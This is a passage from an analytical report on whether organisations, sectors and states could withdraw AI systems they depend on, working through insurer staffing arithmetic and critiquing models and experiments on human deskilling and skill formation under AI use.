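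The insurer in the example lost the ability to withdraw suddenly when it went from 120 handlers to 119. Probably nobody noticed, because the AI was working and the departure saved $60,000 a year. If the insurer had been able to find 20 trained people within a month, it would have needed only 100 handlers of its own. An insurer that knows its minimum can decide whether to pay to maintain it. Keeping 80 handlers it doesn't need for daily business would cost $4.8 million a year. A contract requiring the supplier to give 150 days' notice might be much cheaper, but it wouldn't help if the supplier collapsed or a regulator banned the system overnight.

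When a withdrawal fails the test, the insurer should also check whether it has set minimum service too high. The example assumes that every claim needs a handler's judgement. Suppose instead that 4,000 of the 6,000 urgent claims are so small and simple that the insurer could pay them unread for a few months and accept some fraud. The 40 handlers could then deal with the other 2,000, and the insurer could withdraw tonight. It would be spending money to reduce the handlers' work, which is sometimes possible even when money can't provide more trained people.

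### Firms, sectors and states

A firm usually has the most ways to shorten restoration time, because it is small compared with the market. It can buy a rival product, hire from competitors, borrow staff from a parent company or contractor, or train its own. But it has little power to compel anyone, so its handlers can resign and it can't make former ones come back.

A whole sector has fewer sources of help than a single firm, because most of the help available to each firm comes from the others. If ten insurers like the one in the example have to withdraw together, they need 800 new handlers. Suppose the sector's training schools can turn out 100 people every 180 days. Training all 800 would then take 1,440 days, or nearly four years. Each insurer may have a sound plan to train 80 people in 180 days, and each plan would work if the other nine insurers did not withdraw. A supervisor who read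 the ten plans separately would approve all of them, although together they need eight times as many training places as the schools have in 180 days.

Doubling the number of training places would halve the 1,440 days, if the schools could find the teachers. The insurers could also withdraw their systems one after another. Without extra places, the schools would have trained 400 people by day 720, enough for five of the ten insurers, so it would make sense to start with those whose systems were doing the most harm. But if the fault lies in a model that all ten use and the danger is immediate, withdrawing in turn would not help the insurers that had to wait.

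A state can do several things that neither a firm nor a sector can. It can order its own staff to other duties, as Britain's benefits department did when it moved 1,400 more people onto its phone lines. It can pay for training places years before anyone needs them and recruit abroad. It may be able to order a supplier to keep a system running for a while, which creates a notice period where there was none. It can also lengthen the tolerance time when the harm comes from a legal deadline, though not when it comes from a medical emergency such as a stroke. For example, if late insurance payments lead to evictions, a government can suspend evictions for three months, which extends the insurer's tolerance time well beyond 30 days.

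With these powers, a state can manage withdrawals that a sector can't, but it has a limit too. Conscripting people doesn't give them the skill to settle an insurance claim. When all of a country's insurers need claims handlers at once, the only trained people left to recruit are abroad, and other countries will be competing for them if they rely on the same AI. There is also no larger body above the state to lend it staff. If the whole world has handed a function to similar systems, the remaining option is to train new staff, which depends on how many people can still teach the work.

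### Leaving alone and leaving together

Firms that all want to leave a technology may stay because none of them wants to go first. Farrell and Klemperer describe this problem for products that are more useful when others use them too, such as a system hospitals use to exchange records. One model they discuss, by Ostrovsky and Schwarz, shows how easily everyone can get stuck. Two users would both be better off if they moved to a new product. Each picks a date for moving, but small accidents make the actual dates slightly unpredictable. Each user can then consider delaying its own move by a day.

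Suppose each of two users loses 3 a day when alone on the new product, compared with both being on the old one, and 1 a day when left behind on the old product, compared with both being on the new one. A user gains by delaying if their chance of going first is above one in four. One of the two has to go first, so their chances add up to one, and at least one user's chance is above one in four. That user postpones, which makes the other more likely to go first. The other then postpones too, so neither ever moves, although both would gain if they both switched.

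Farrell and Klemperer mention several ways users can manage a switch. A large user may suffer less from being the only one to switch for a while, and others may follow it. Users can also agree on a common standard, or run both products during the change. All of these should help hospitals that agree on leaving a shared AI system and disagree only about when.

Competition makes withdrawal harder, because an insurer may do best if its rivals withdraw and it doesn't. Suppose the insurer in the example makes a profit of $8 million a year. If it withdraws alone, customers won't accept slow payment when nine competitors pay at once, so it needs all 160 extra handlers. They cost $9.6 million, which turns its profit into a loss of $1.6 million. It could raise its prices, but that could also drive customers away. If all ten insurers withdraw, none offers faster payment, so each can run at minimum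 service for a time with 80 extra handlers. Its profit falls to $3.2 million, but it survives.

A voluntary agreement is unlikely to achieve this, because any insurer that quietly kept its AI would take customers from the others. Someone must be able to enforce the withdrawal on all ten insurers. Even then, the rule may not reach a foreign competitor that sells over the internet.

Withdrawing together solves the insurers' money problem but worsens their staffing problem. An insurer that leaves alone can fill 80 of the 100 training places and be ready in 180 days, but it may go bankrupt. If ten insurers leave together, they can all stay solvent, but they need almost four years. A regulator that orders a joint withdrawal to be fair to everyone may therefore turn a ruinous withdrawal into an impossible one. Withdrawing in stages would reduce the pressure on the schools, but the early leavers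 would face cheaper rivals for years and would probably need compensation from them.

### Other places to draw the line

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a different point of no return for governments that hand more and more decisions to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. Beyond this "reversibility threshold", he argues, a government can't rebuild its human expertise through normal institutional processes. Rebuilding would take so much money for so long, in competition with AI systems that already do the work efficiently, that it becomes "rationally infeasible for institutions".

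By this definition, a withdrawal that nobody has good reason to pay for is already irreversible. Sahoo acknowledges that an institution past the threshold could "theoretically rebuild" its expertise, but argues that a rational one won't. If the AI saves the insurer $4.8 million a year and nobody forces it to withdraw, it will never hire the 80 handlers, and Sahoo could call its position irreversible. By the time-based test, however, the insurer can withdraw whenever it has 150 days' notice. An order from a regulator or a subsidy of $4.8 million a year would be enough to make it do so, though no subsidy would get it through a sudden withdrawal.

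Sahoo backs the threshold with a simple model. Human capacity shrinks each year by 8 per cent multiplied by the share of decisions delegated to AI, and by a further 9 per cent if the capacity goes unused. A government that delegated everything would lose 17 per cent a year and have about 6 per cent left after 15 years. In the model, governments cross the threshold after 15 to 20 years. With slower rates of loss they take 40 to 50 years, and with faster ones 8 to 12. Sahoo finds it reassuring that a threshold appears in all three cases. But the equation has no term for rebuilding, so capacity can never rise. Such a model will produce a point of no return at almost any rate of loss, so it can't show whether one exists in real governments.

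His historical evidence is American federal spending on prevention, such as preparedness and long-term planning. He estimates that it fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and never recovered after the financial crisis. He also gives these sums as roughly 86 and 52 per cent of all federal spending, which can't be right, since the total runs to trillions. If the dollar figures are sound, the government did not restore this spending even though Congress could have voted the money in any of those years. That fits his claim about incentives, but it is not evidence that the government was unable to restore the spending.

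The incentive problem still matters in practice, because a firm that sees no reason to keep its handlers will let them go, and withdrawing at short notice then changes from unattractive to impossible. Sahoo's threshold can serve as an early warning of this. But withdrawal can also become impossible without first becoming unattractive. A hospital whose supplier has just gone bankrupt may have strong reasons to restore its old procedure, and the money to do it, but be too late.

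Sienicki and Sienicki set a much stricter condition for the extreme case they call permanent human disempowerment. Humanity would have to permanently lose its influence over the long-term future, along with any realistic means of regaining it. Delegating decisions to AI, even on a large scale, is not enough. The insurer is nowhere near meeting this condition, since its sudden withdrawal is impossible on Monday but would be feasible by the autumn. Most impossible withdrawals are probably also impossible only by a certain date, which people usually leave out when they call them "irreversible".

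Political philosophers have a similar debate about what it means for a reform to be feasible. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Lawford-Smith call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if we could bring it about. They separate hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, from soft ones, such as a country's economy, institutions and culture. A plan that conflicts with a hard constraint is infeasible. Soft constraints make a plan more or less feasible by changing how likely it is to succeed if people try.

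On this account, a shortage of money is a soft constraint, and so is an insurer's reluctance to spend it. The shortage of handlers is harder to classify. No law of nature limits a country to 40 handlers, and training can remove the shortage over several years, so it is plainly a soft constraint over that period. But within 30 days it works just like a hard one, because no amount of effort will get 80 people through a 180-day course. This example gives some support to critics who have argued that the line between hard and soft constraints is a false one. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith can answer that their account also distinguishes what is feasible now from what could become feasible later, which is close to the distinction the notice period makes in the test.

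Their idea of degrees is also useful, because nobody knows a restoration time exactly. An insurer with 150 days' notice and a 180-day course would do better to report a 50 per cent chance of being ready than to tick a box marked "possible". With 250 days' notice, the chance might be 95 per cent, which a cautious regulator might accept.

Another objection to this approach is that it measures how likely people are to succeed if they try, and so misses whatever stops them from trying. Sahoo's governments are stuck because something stops them from trying. A regulator may need both approaches. To set a deadline for the insurer, it has to know whether 80 people can finish their training in time, but to predict whether the insurer would ever withdraw voluntarily, it has to look at the $4.8 million a year.

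## Dependence on scale and dependence on skill

The insurer's 40 handlers could settle 2,000 claims a day because each of them still settled 50 and got them right. After several years of letting an AI do the work, neither assumption is safe. An organisation's capacity without AI is roughly

number of people × output per person × share of that output that is good enough.

Suppose the insurer has kept 120 handlers, enough to settle the 6,000 claims a day it needs if each could still handle 50. After years of approving the AI's decisions, each handler working without it now manages 35 claims a day and gets one in five wrong. Together they would settle 120 × 35 × 0.8 = 3,360 claims a day correctly, about as many as 67 practised handlers would.

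With scale dependence, the first number is too small for the volume of work. With skill dependence, the second or third has fallen because people have stopped practising. The second can also fall without any loss of skill. If the insurer has scrapped its old claims software, a competent handler may lose half the day looking things up, and fixing this would take new software rather than training.

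The formula understates the harm of bad work because it counts a wrongly settled claim as an unsettled one. A wrongly refused claim looks finished, so it is harder to find than one still waiting in the queue. An insurer with few reliable handlers may therefore do better to send all the difficult claims to them and accept a longer queue.

### Too few people, or people out of practice

An organisation with too few people can recruit, deal with urgent cases first, or reduce demand. The last two work almost immediately, but they help less when the problem is a lack of skill, since deciding which cases are urgent is often one of the skills that have faded. Recruitment also helps less if everyone in the profession has been using the same AI.

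The remedy for faded skill is practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, treats the loss of a skill people once had as the simplest kind of AI-related harm to fix, at least in principle, by bringing back the practice that the AI displaced. How long this takes depends on how far the skill has fallen. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, gives a formula for it, in which a person working without AI closes a constant fraction of the remaining gap to full skill each year:

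rebuild time = (1/κ) × ln[(full skill − present skill) / (full skill − required skill)].

Here κ is the speed of learning. If full skill is 1, the required level is 0.8 and κ is 0.5 a year, a lapsed expert at 0.7 needs about ten months to reach the required level, while a newcomer at 0.2 needs nearly three years. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a hospital planning to withdraw an AI should look first for people who used to do the work, including those it has moved to other jobs.

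Scale dependence is fairly easy to spot from personnel records, which list headcount, vacancies and how many staff are close to retirement. Loss of skill is harder to monitor. *AI as Teammate* calls it the most visible of the failures it considers, because people start doing worse in assessments they used to pass. But the decline is visible only where someone assesses them without the AI, as a medical school might. Most employers see only the combined work of person and AI, which can improve while the person gets worse. *The generative paradox* (2026) calls this the performance paradox. A hospital's error rate with AI therefore doesn't show whether its doctors are losing skill. The hospital would learn more by recording when each doctor last handled a case alone and by testing a few of them without AI.

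### A trillion words a month

Machine translation is a clear case of scale dependence, because many people can translate but far too few to handle the present volume. Google's services translate around 1 trillion words a month (Yao 2026, *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*).

The figures for humans are much rougher. *Why There Are About 333,000 Professional Translators and Interpreters in the World* (2014) gives its estimate in the title. Universal Translation Services' *How Many Translators are There in the World?* gives a figure of 640,000 without naming the source. Another translation company, Day Translations, puts a professional's output at 2,000 words a day.

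At that speed a translator produces 44,000 words in a month of 22 working days.

| | 333,000 translators | 640,000 translators |
|---|---|---|
| Words a day | 0.67 billion | 1.28 billion |
| Words a month | 14.7 billion | 28.2 billion |
| Share of Google's monthly volume | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Matching Google's output would take about 23 million translators, even if they all dropped their present work. The lower estimate of the number of translators is old and may be too low. IBISWorld, a market-research firm, counts 101,893 people employed in translation and interpreting services in the United States alone in 2026. But even if the world total were a million, people could translate less than 5 per cent of what Google does, and Google is only one supplier.

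This doesn't make withdrawal impossible, because minimum service is probably a tiny part of the trillion words. According to Yao, people use the service for menus and slang, about a third of mobile users use it to learn a language, and the phrase translated most often is "thank you". Hardly any of this ever had a human translator, and losing it would do no irreparable harm. If the essential part (court papers, consent forms, instructions for medicines) is below about 1.5 per cent of the total, the world's translators could cover it even on the lower estimate. Google counts words but not what depends on them, so its figures can't be used to work out the essential share.

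The average also hides the worst gaps. Google offers more than 60,000 possible language pairs. If 333,000 translators were spread evenly, each pair would have five or six, but they aren't spread evenly. People translating between English and Spanish would manage, but a shorter queue for them wouldn't help a doctor who needs to question a patient at three in the morning in a language nobody else in the city speaks. If many translators now mostly correct machine drafts, 2,000 words a day may be more than they could produce alone, in which case some of this scale dependence is really skill dependence.

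### How one shortage becomes the other

People learn much of a skilled job by working alongside an expert. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) builds an economic model of this process, in which a novice who works with an expert reaches the expert's level a generation later. In the model, the future supply of experts depends on having both current experts and jobs for novices, and automating entry-level work removes those jobs.

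The insurer's calculation changes a good deal if its own handlers have to train the newcomers. Suppose a handler who stops settling claims can train four people in 180 days. With 40 handlers, the insurer can assign 20 to train the 80 newcomers it needs while the other 20 go on settling 1,000 claims a day. With only ten, all of them have to teach. They train 40 new handlers in the first 180 days, and then some of the resulting 50 handlers train the remaining 70. This takes 360 days, and nobody is free to settle claims during the first 180. With two handlers, the insurer needs three rounds of training, or 540 days, and with none it can't train anyone.

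An insurer that gradually goes from 40 handlers to two has a scale problem for most of the decline. Near the end it also has a skill problem because it is losing its ability to train new handlers, though each remaining one is as good as ever. It loses that ability faster if the remaining handlers only supervise the AI and get rusty. In a passage from *The Augmentation Trap* that Catrinescu quotes, Caosun and Aral (2026) write that once experienced practitioners lose their skills "there are not enough left to train the next generation".

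Catrinescu extends their model to a firm with junior and senior staff. Juniors become senior only by practising unaided on work the AI can't do, and the amount of such work shrinks as the AI improves. In the baseline run, the firm has too few seniors from 2032 and leaves 1.5 per cent of its tasks undone by 2035 and 9 per cent by 2050. If the firm gives juniors a share of the hard work and accepts worse results for a while, the number of seniors recovers to within 2 per cent of what the firm needs. The mechanism is more believable than the dates, which depend on how fast AI takes over work that now needs judgement. Catrinescu acknowledges having no measurement of that rate.

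There is some evidence that fewer people are starting careers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Catrinescu cites American payroll data in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those occupations is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed ones, with no comparable gap for experienced workers. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* warns that the next generation of senior experts won't "arrive on schedule". But the European Central Bank attributes most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy, and IBM has said it will triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff.

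Such a shortage can develop without AI. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) cites American federal agencies that still run critical systems in COBOL, an old programming language. Government auditors found that too few people with COBOL skills remain, which endangers the agencies' work and makes the systems more expensive to replace. The agencies are roughly at the stage of the insurer with ten handlers. They can still recover, but the people who would teach newcomers are busy keeping the systems running.

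### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, claim that a loss of this kind can become nearly permanent. Their model tracks two quantities between 0 and 1, human capability *H* and delegation *D* (the share of tasks that people hand to AI).

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

The first equation contains the model's three assumptions. Learning requires some existing capability, hence the factor *H* + ε, where ε is a small capacity (0.01) to learn from almost nothing. Learning also requires practice, so it slows as *D* rises. Disuse causes forgetting at rate β. The factor 1 − *H* just makes learning taper off near mastery, and α sets the speed of learning.

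In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability *K* exceeds their own and when the average delegation around them, *D̄*, is higher. The constants γ and δ set the strength of these two effects. As long as *K* is below 1, the system can settle into either full skill with no delegation or no skill with total delegation, depending on where people start. With a better AI, more people end up in the second state. The name comes from ecology, where giving prey more food can destabilise both prey and predators.

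A similar trap arises through a different mechanism in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026). The model first holds constant the share of tasks delegated to AI, *p*. Skill then settles at (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*), where Δ is the strength of forgetting, regardless of its starting level. If Δ is 2, skill settles at one third of its full level when half of all tasks are delegated, and at its full level when no AI is used.

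Two end states appear only when people adjust how much they delegate by comparing the AI's results with their own. If the AI's skill and the learner's are both 0.5 and Δ is again 2, a learner who starts out delegating more than a third of tasks gradually loses all skill, while one who starts below a third gradually reaches full skill. In both models, therefore, people get trapped because they are free to keep delegating, and an organisation removes that freedom when it withdraws the AI.

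### The threshold near 0.85

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people at different levels of AI capability (*K*). Average human capability stayed above 0.80 while *K* was below 0.80. It fell to 0.594 at *K* = 0.85, to 0.162 at 0.90 and to 0.045 at 0.95. They place the critical threshold near 0.85, where the drop is steepest. The threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92 when they varied the learning rate, the forgetting rate, social pressure and the range of tasks the AI covers.

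The equations have no threshold at 0.85. In them, full skill remains stable until *K* reaches 1, but random variation in the simulation pushes people into the trap sooner. The simulated people also start with a capability of about 0.8. Delegation grows when the AI is better than the person, and an AI at 0.85 starts just ahead of them, which probably helps explain the threshold. When Park and colleagues ran the equations from a capability of 0.95 and almost no delegation, people kept nearly full skill at every *K* below 1. The figure of 0.85 may therefore depend as much on the starting point as on anything about AI.

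### How long would recovery take?

The most alarming claim is that after ten years of delegation, a society would need centuries of practice without AI to regain its skill. The supporting calculation assumes that the AI is gone, delegation stays at zero, and capability starts at zero. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, capability at first grows by αε, or 0.0005, per unit of time. Park and colleagues conclude that reaching half of full capability takes about 1/(αε), or 2,000, units of time.

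This is a mistake. Capability grows that slowly only at the very beginning, because each gain in *H* speeds up further learning. (Even at the initial rate, getting to one half would take 1,000 units and not 2,000.) With *D* = 0, the first equation has an exact solution, and the time from zero to one half is

*t* = ln[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)] ≈ 4.6/α.

For α = 0.05 that is about 92 units, so the published figure is about 22 times too long. Elsewhere, the same paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same ε, which matches the equation if capability starts at 0.01 instead of zero. Recovery is faster than it looks because every round of training produces more teachers, which is why the insurer's two handlers needed only three rounds.

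Recovery could still take centuries if people learn slowly enough. The paper uses three learning rates: 1.0 when fitting the model to individual studies, 0.05 in the simulations and 0.013 when fitting it to school test scores. At these rates, going from no capability to half capability takes 4.6, 92 and about 350 units of time respectively. The last rate is per year, so recovering from a total loss would take centuries. But at the forgetting rate from the same fit, 0.004 a year, ten years of complete delegation would reduce capability by about 4 per cent, and roughly eight years of practice would restore it.

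Continued delegation doesn't explain the 2,000 units either, since the calculation sets delegation to zero, but it does explain why the model's results generally look so hopeless. Suppose the AI becomes useless (*K* drops to 0) but people can still choose to use it. If they have almost no skill and nearly everyone delegates, the social-pressure term outweighs the rest of the second equation, and they delegate more and more to a machine that can do nothing. This is an oddity of the equation, because an organisation that switches the system off sets delegation to zero whatever people prefer.

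Recovery is also much slower if learning is assumed to require existing capability. The learning rule that Catrinescu takes from Caosun and Aral drops this assumption, and under it a person goes from zero to half skill in 0.69/κ, more than six times faster at the same rate. The faster rule seems more realistic for one person with a good teacher. The slower one suits a whole profession, whose newcomers learn from its existing members, though manuals, training programmes and apprenticeships help even then. When Park and colleagues raise ε from 0.01 to 0.25, recovery time drops from 77.8 units to 28.

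At least on this model, "nearly irreversible" is therefore the wrong description of a forced withdrawal, though withdrawing by a particular date may still be impossible. If one unit of time is a week, 92 units is most of two years, which is longer than a hospital's patients can wait.

### One AI-free day a week

Park and colleagues also simulated a rule that people must do some of their work without AI, with *K* at 0.9.

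| Work done without AI by rule | Capability at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The paper correctly reports that the 20 per cent rule, one day in a five-day week, preserves 92 per cent more capability than no rule. But its introduction is wrong to say that the rule preserves "the majority of human capability". Capability under the rule is 0.305, which is less than a third of full skill and well under half of the 0.8 that people started with. That is barely above the 0.3 that the paper marks as collapse. Only the 40 per cent rule reaches 0.5, the level it marks for resilience.

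Taken at face value, the model supports two AI-free days a week, a rule that it would be much harder to persuade a hospital or a bank to adopt. Breakdowns have a similar benefit in the model. When the AI fails a quarter of the time, capability ends at 0.346 instead of 0.127. It is easy to believe that practice helps, but the amounts shouldn't guide policy until someone has tied the model to real work.

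### What the data can and can't support

Park and colleagues begin with four studies of students, endoscopists, people using satellite navigation and airline pilots. From each, they take one measured decline and calculate the forgetting rate that would produce it. For the endoscopists, a 21 per cent fall over 12 weeks gives β = 0.02 a week. Adjusting one constant can always match one number, so a fall of 5 or 60 per cent would have fitted just as well. Park and colleagues concede that these fits have no degrees of freedom. The calculation also leaves out learning, so it can't show how fast people recover.

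Some of the declines don't really measure forgetting. The students did 17 per cent worse than a comparison group that had studied without AI, which may mean they learned less in the first place. The 38 per cent for pilots is the proportion who failed certain tasks, but the model uses it as a 38 per cent loss of capability, even though a pilot who narrowly fails has not lost all ability.

The larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Internet use in each country stands in for delegation. The model fits the 102 scores closely (*R*² = 0.946) with three constants, and beats rivals that need 16 or 30 on a measure that penalises extra constants. But three constants shared by all the countries can't represent their different starting scores. The model presumably takes those scores from the data, while the 16-constant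 rival is penalised for estimating them. Counting the 15 starting scores as constants would add about 69 points to the model's penalty, more than its 26-point lead over that rival.

Internet use is also a poor measure of delegating mathematics to a machine, and each round of PISA tests different teenagers, so the data can't show whether any individual forgets mathematics. The paper acknowledges that it can't establish cause. The bigger gap is that the test treats delegation as an outside input to the first equation and leaves out the second equation, which produces the trap.

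Finally, the paper estimates *K* by dividing an AI model's score on four benchmarks, including medical and bar exams, by the score of human experts. GPT-3.5 gets 0.57, GPT-4 gets 0.86 and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, gets 0.96. By this measure, AI crossed the threshold in March 2023. But exam results don't measure how much of a job people delegate to AI, and because the paper caps each ratio at 1, the scale has almost no room left for the models released since. The paper describes the threshold as a hypothesis derived from its model, not an established fact, which is fair and more cautious than the abstract.

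### Capability debt

Concern about lost skills doesn't depend on a threshold. Rohde argues that organisations build up "capability debt" when they maintain visible output by weakening the skills, review and apprenticeships that reliable work depends on. When AI produces plausible work, managers conclude that it has replaced the ability behind that work and hire fewer people. Checking the output then takes more effort than they expected, undocumented knowledge leaves with the people who had it, and fewer juniors learn the job. When many firms do this at once, the economy has fewer people who can repair what breaks.

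Frimpong's "capability debris" is what organisations find after removing an AI, whereas Rohde's debt grows while the AI is working well. Rohde's idea is more useful to managers because they can still do something about the problem. *The generative paradox* similarly argues that decisions that are each efficient can together leave too few people able to recover from a failure or teach a successor. An organisation's accounts show the savings within the year but never show this loss of ability.

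Rohde's paper synthesizes other people's research and measures none of this itself. Its best evidence comes from software, including a trial of early-2025 AI tools, which are now badly out of date. Rohde accepts that AI can help disciplined teams that keep human review, and objects mainly to using it as a reason to cut staff and training.

The word "debt" is also too strong, because a debt must be repaid, while losing a skill harms an organisation only if it needs that skill again. If the insurer never has to withdraw its AI, letting 80 handlers go simply saved it money.

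Many lost skills have turned out not to matter. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that Plato condemned writing because people would stop using their memories, and few now think that literacy made anyone stupider. It also cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) raises the long record of such alarms as an objection to a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in which people who rely on AI stop adding to shared knowledge until that knowledge collapses. That result depends on how readily people reduce their own effort when AI is available, which nobody has measured.

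Park and colleagues answer with their own rough estimates that calculators cover about 1 per cent of mental work and AI might cover 80 per cent. They also tested whether people could compensate by getting better at something else. In a version of their model with two skills, putting the time saved on one into the other raises total capability slightly, but only while the AI is good at just one of them. Total capability is the wrong measure for withdrawal, though, because radiologists who can no longer read X-rays can't make up for it by being better at talking to patients.

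The calculator is a weaker precedent than it seems, for a different reason. People can safely forget how to do long division largely because nobody can take all the calculators away. Millions of them work without a supplier's permission, and any supermarket sells replacements. A hospital that rents its AI from one company could lose access suddenly, as users of Claude Fable 5 did in a single afternoon. Running a model on its own computers would reduce that risk, but wouldn't help if doctors discovered that every model of that type misses the same tumours.

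An organisation can therefore let a skill lapse if it is confident that it will always have a substitute, or that it could drop the function. The insurer could pay its 4,000 small urgent claims unread for a few months, so it can let its staff lose the skill of assessing them. It still needs to be able to judge the other 2,000, so it needs to keep some people who can teach that skill.

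## What happens to people's work when AI is taken away

Almost anyone does worse after losing a helpful tool. An accountant without her spreadsheet works more slowly, but that doesn't mean she has forgotten how to do accounts. Researchers therefore can't tell whether AI has made people less skilled just by comparing their work before and after it is taken away.

Suppose a trainee solves 60 per cent of problems before she gets an AI and 80 per cent with its help. If she returns to 60 per cent when her employer removes it, she has lost only the AI's help. If she falls to 50, her own ability has declined. But if other trainees spent the same months practising without AI and now solve 70 per cent, even a return to 60 means she has missed ten points of learning. *AI as Teammate* uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill someone already had, which might explain the fall to 50. The missing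 ten points reflect skill she never developed. An organisation planning to withdraw an AI needs to know which of these has happened, because someone out of practice usually recovers faster than a beginner learns.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with cheap AI help, expensive AI help or none, and then alone again. Every group improved. The average reward rate, the experiment's measure of performance, rose by 1.95 without AI, by 1.66 with expensive AI and by 1.32 with cheap AI. The people with cheap AI showed no harm compared with their own earlier scores, but they improved about a third less than the group without AI. The evidence for this difference between the groups is weak, since it passes only a lenient statistical test. People's results with AI also systematically overestimated how well they would do alone afterwards.

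### Skills that never formed

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment in mathematics classes at a high school. Some students practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT, some with GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, and some with neither. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The material covered about 15 per cent of the curriculum in each of three grades.

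Nearly a thousand students took part, according to the abstract of an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. With AI, performance rose by 48 per cent for students using GPT Base and by 127 per cent for those using GPT Tutor. When the students later sat an exam without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had access. Park and colleagues, who fitted their model of skill loss to this result, report that the students were exposed to AI for four 90-minute sessions and that GPT Tutor eliminated the decline.

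Like the trainee with the missing ten points, the students probably learned less rather than forgot what they knew. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that people who use such tools "as a crutch" may never build the underlying skills.

An employer could copy the remedy fairly easily. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this research, notes that the two tools used the same underlying model but had different prompts and guardrails. It also describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large gain, but they did the work themselves and the AI only coached. The review cautions that these trials randomised which tool people used, not how they thought while using it, so the usual explanation that students learn when they do the thinking is plausible but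 unproven.

Professional programmers showed a similar gap when they had to learn something new. For the trial in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), Anthropic recruited 52 mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year but didn't know Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code). They had 35 minutes to build two features using Trio, with or without an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be chance. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Anthropic's account gives this as "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the hand-coders' score.

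The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. Staff need this skill after a withdrawal, when they have to repair code that the AI wrote. How people used the assistant seemed to matter too. Four participants who left all the coding to it took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Two who had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the result took 24 minutes and scored 86 per cent. With groups this small, those two may have been better programmers to begin with. None of the participants knew Trio beforehand, so they had no knowledge of it to lose, and the quiz came too soon to show what either group would remember a month later.

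*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested whether 55 students could recall a line of their code, first just after they submitted it and again later. In the first test, 85 per cent of the 26 students who worked without AI recalled a line accurately, against 48 per cent of the 29 who used it. By the later test, the share who could recall no line had risen from 24 to 41 per cent in the AI group but was still 4 per cent in the other. The AI group had spent about half as long on one of the tasks (5.9 minutes against 11.4), which may explain much of the difference in recall. Students who can't remember a line of their code may still be competent programmers, but a team that barely remembers its own software will need longer to take over maintaining it.

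Other experiments found no loss, or a small gain. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI assistance made no difference to how accurately people understood code, but participants got full marks on about half the tasks, so a difference would have been hard to detect. Their reaction times, a measure of mental workload, were 11.2 per cent longer with AI and stayed longer during a later quiz without it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), less educated participants who had used AI did modestly better on follow-up questions without it. The questions came immediately afterwards and concerned the same task, so the paper describes the gain as "carry over" rather than learning.

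### Less skill or less effort?

People can also do worse without AI because they give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for the control group.

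Some of that gap probably comes from whom the researchers counted. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of 163 people in the control group but only six of 191 in the AI group, presumably because weak participants could copy the AI's answers and stay in. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and for the second experiment they recruited 667 people and screened them with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71 against 77 per cent).

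Most of the AI group (61 per cent) reported that they had mainly asked for answers, and their success rate was on average 11 points lower on the final problems than on the preliminary ones. The control group's rate rose by one point, and the rate among people who had asked the AI for hints rose by five.

The people who had asked the AI for answers did worse without it than they had on the baseline test. They more likely stopped trying than forgot how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour, and they skipped more problems than the control group. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers and denies them the experience of working through difficulties. The groups may also have differed from the start in ways the baseline test missed, because people chose how to use the AI. The few who ignored it solved 89 per cent of the final problems, far more than the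 control group, which had no access to AI.

The participants earned $3.40 no matter how many problems they solved, and they could skip any problem without penalty. A nurse treating a patient has stronger reasons to persist. The loss of effort may therefore matter less in a hospital than in an online experiment, unless it accumulates over years of use, which can't be tested in sessions this short. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Barcaui (2025) that found lasting declines among undergraduates after coursework with AI, but those students were also learning something for the first time.

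### Colonoscopy before, during and after AI

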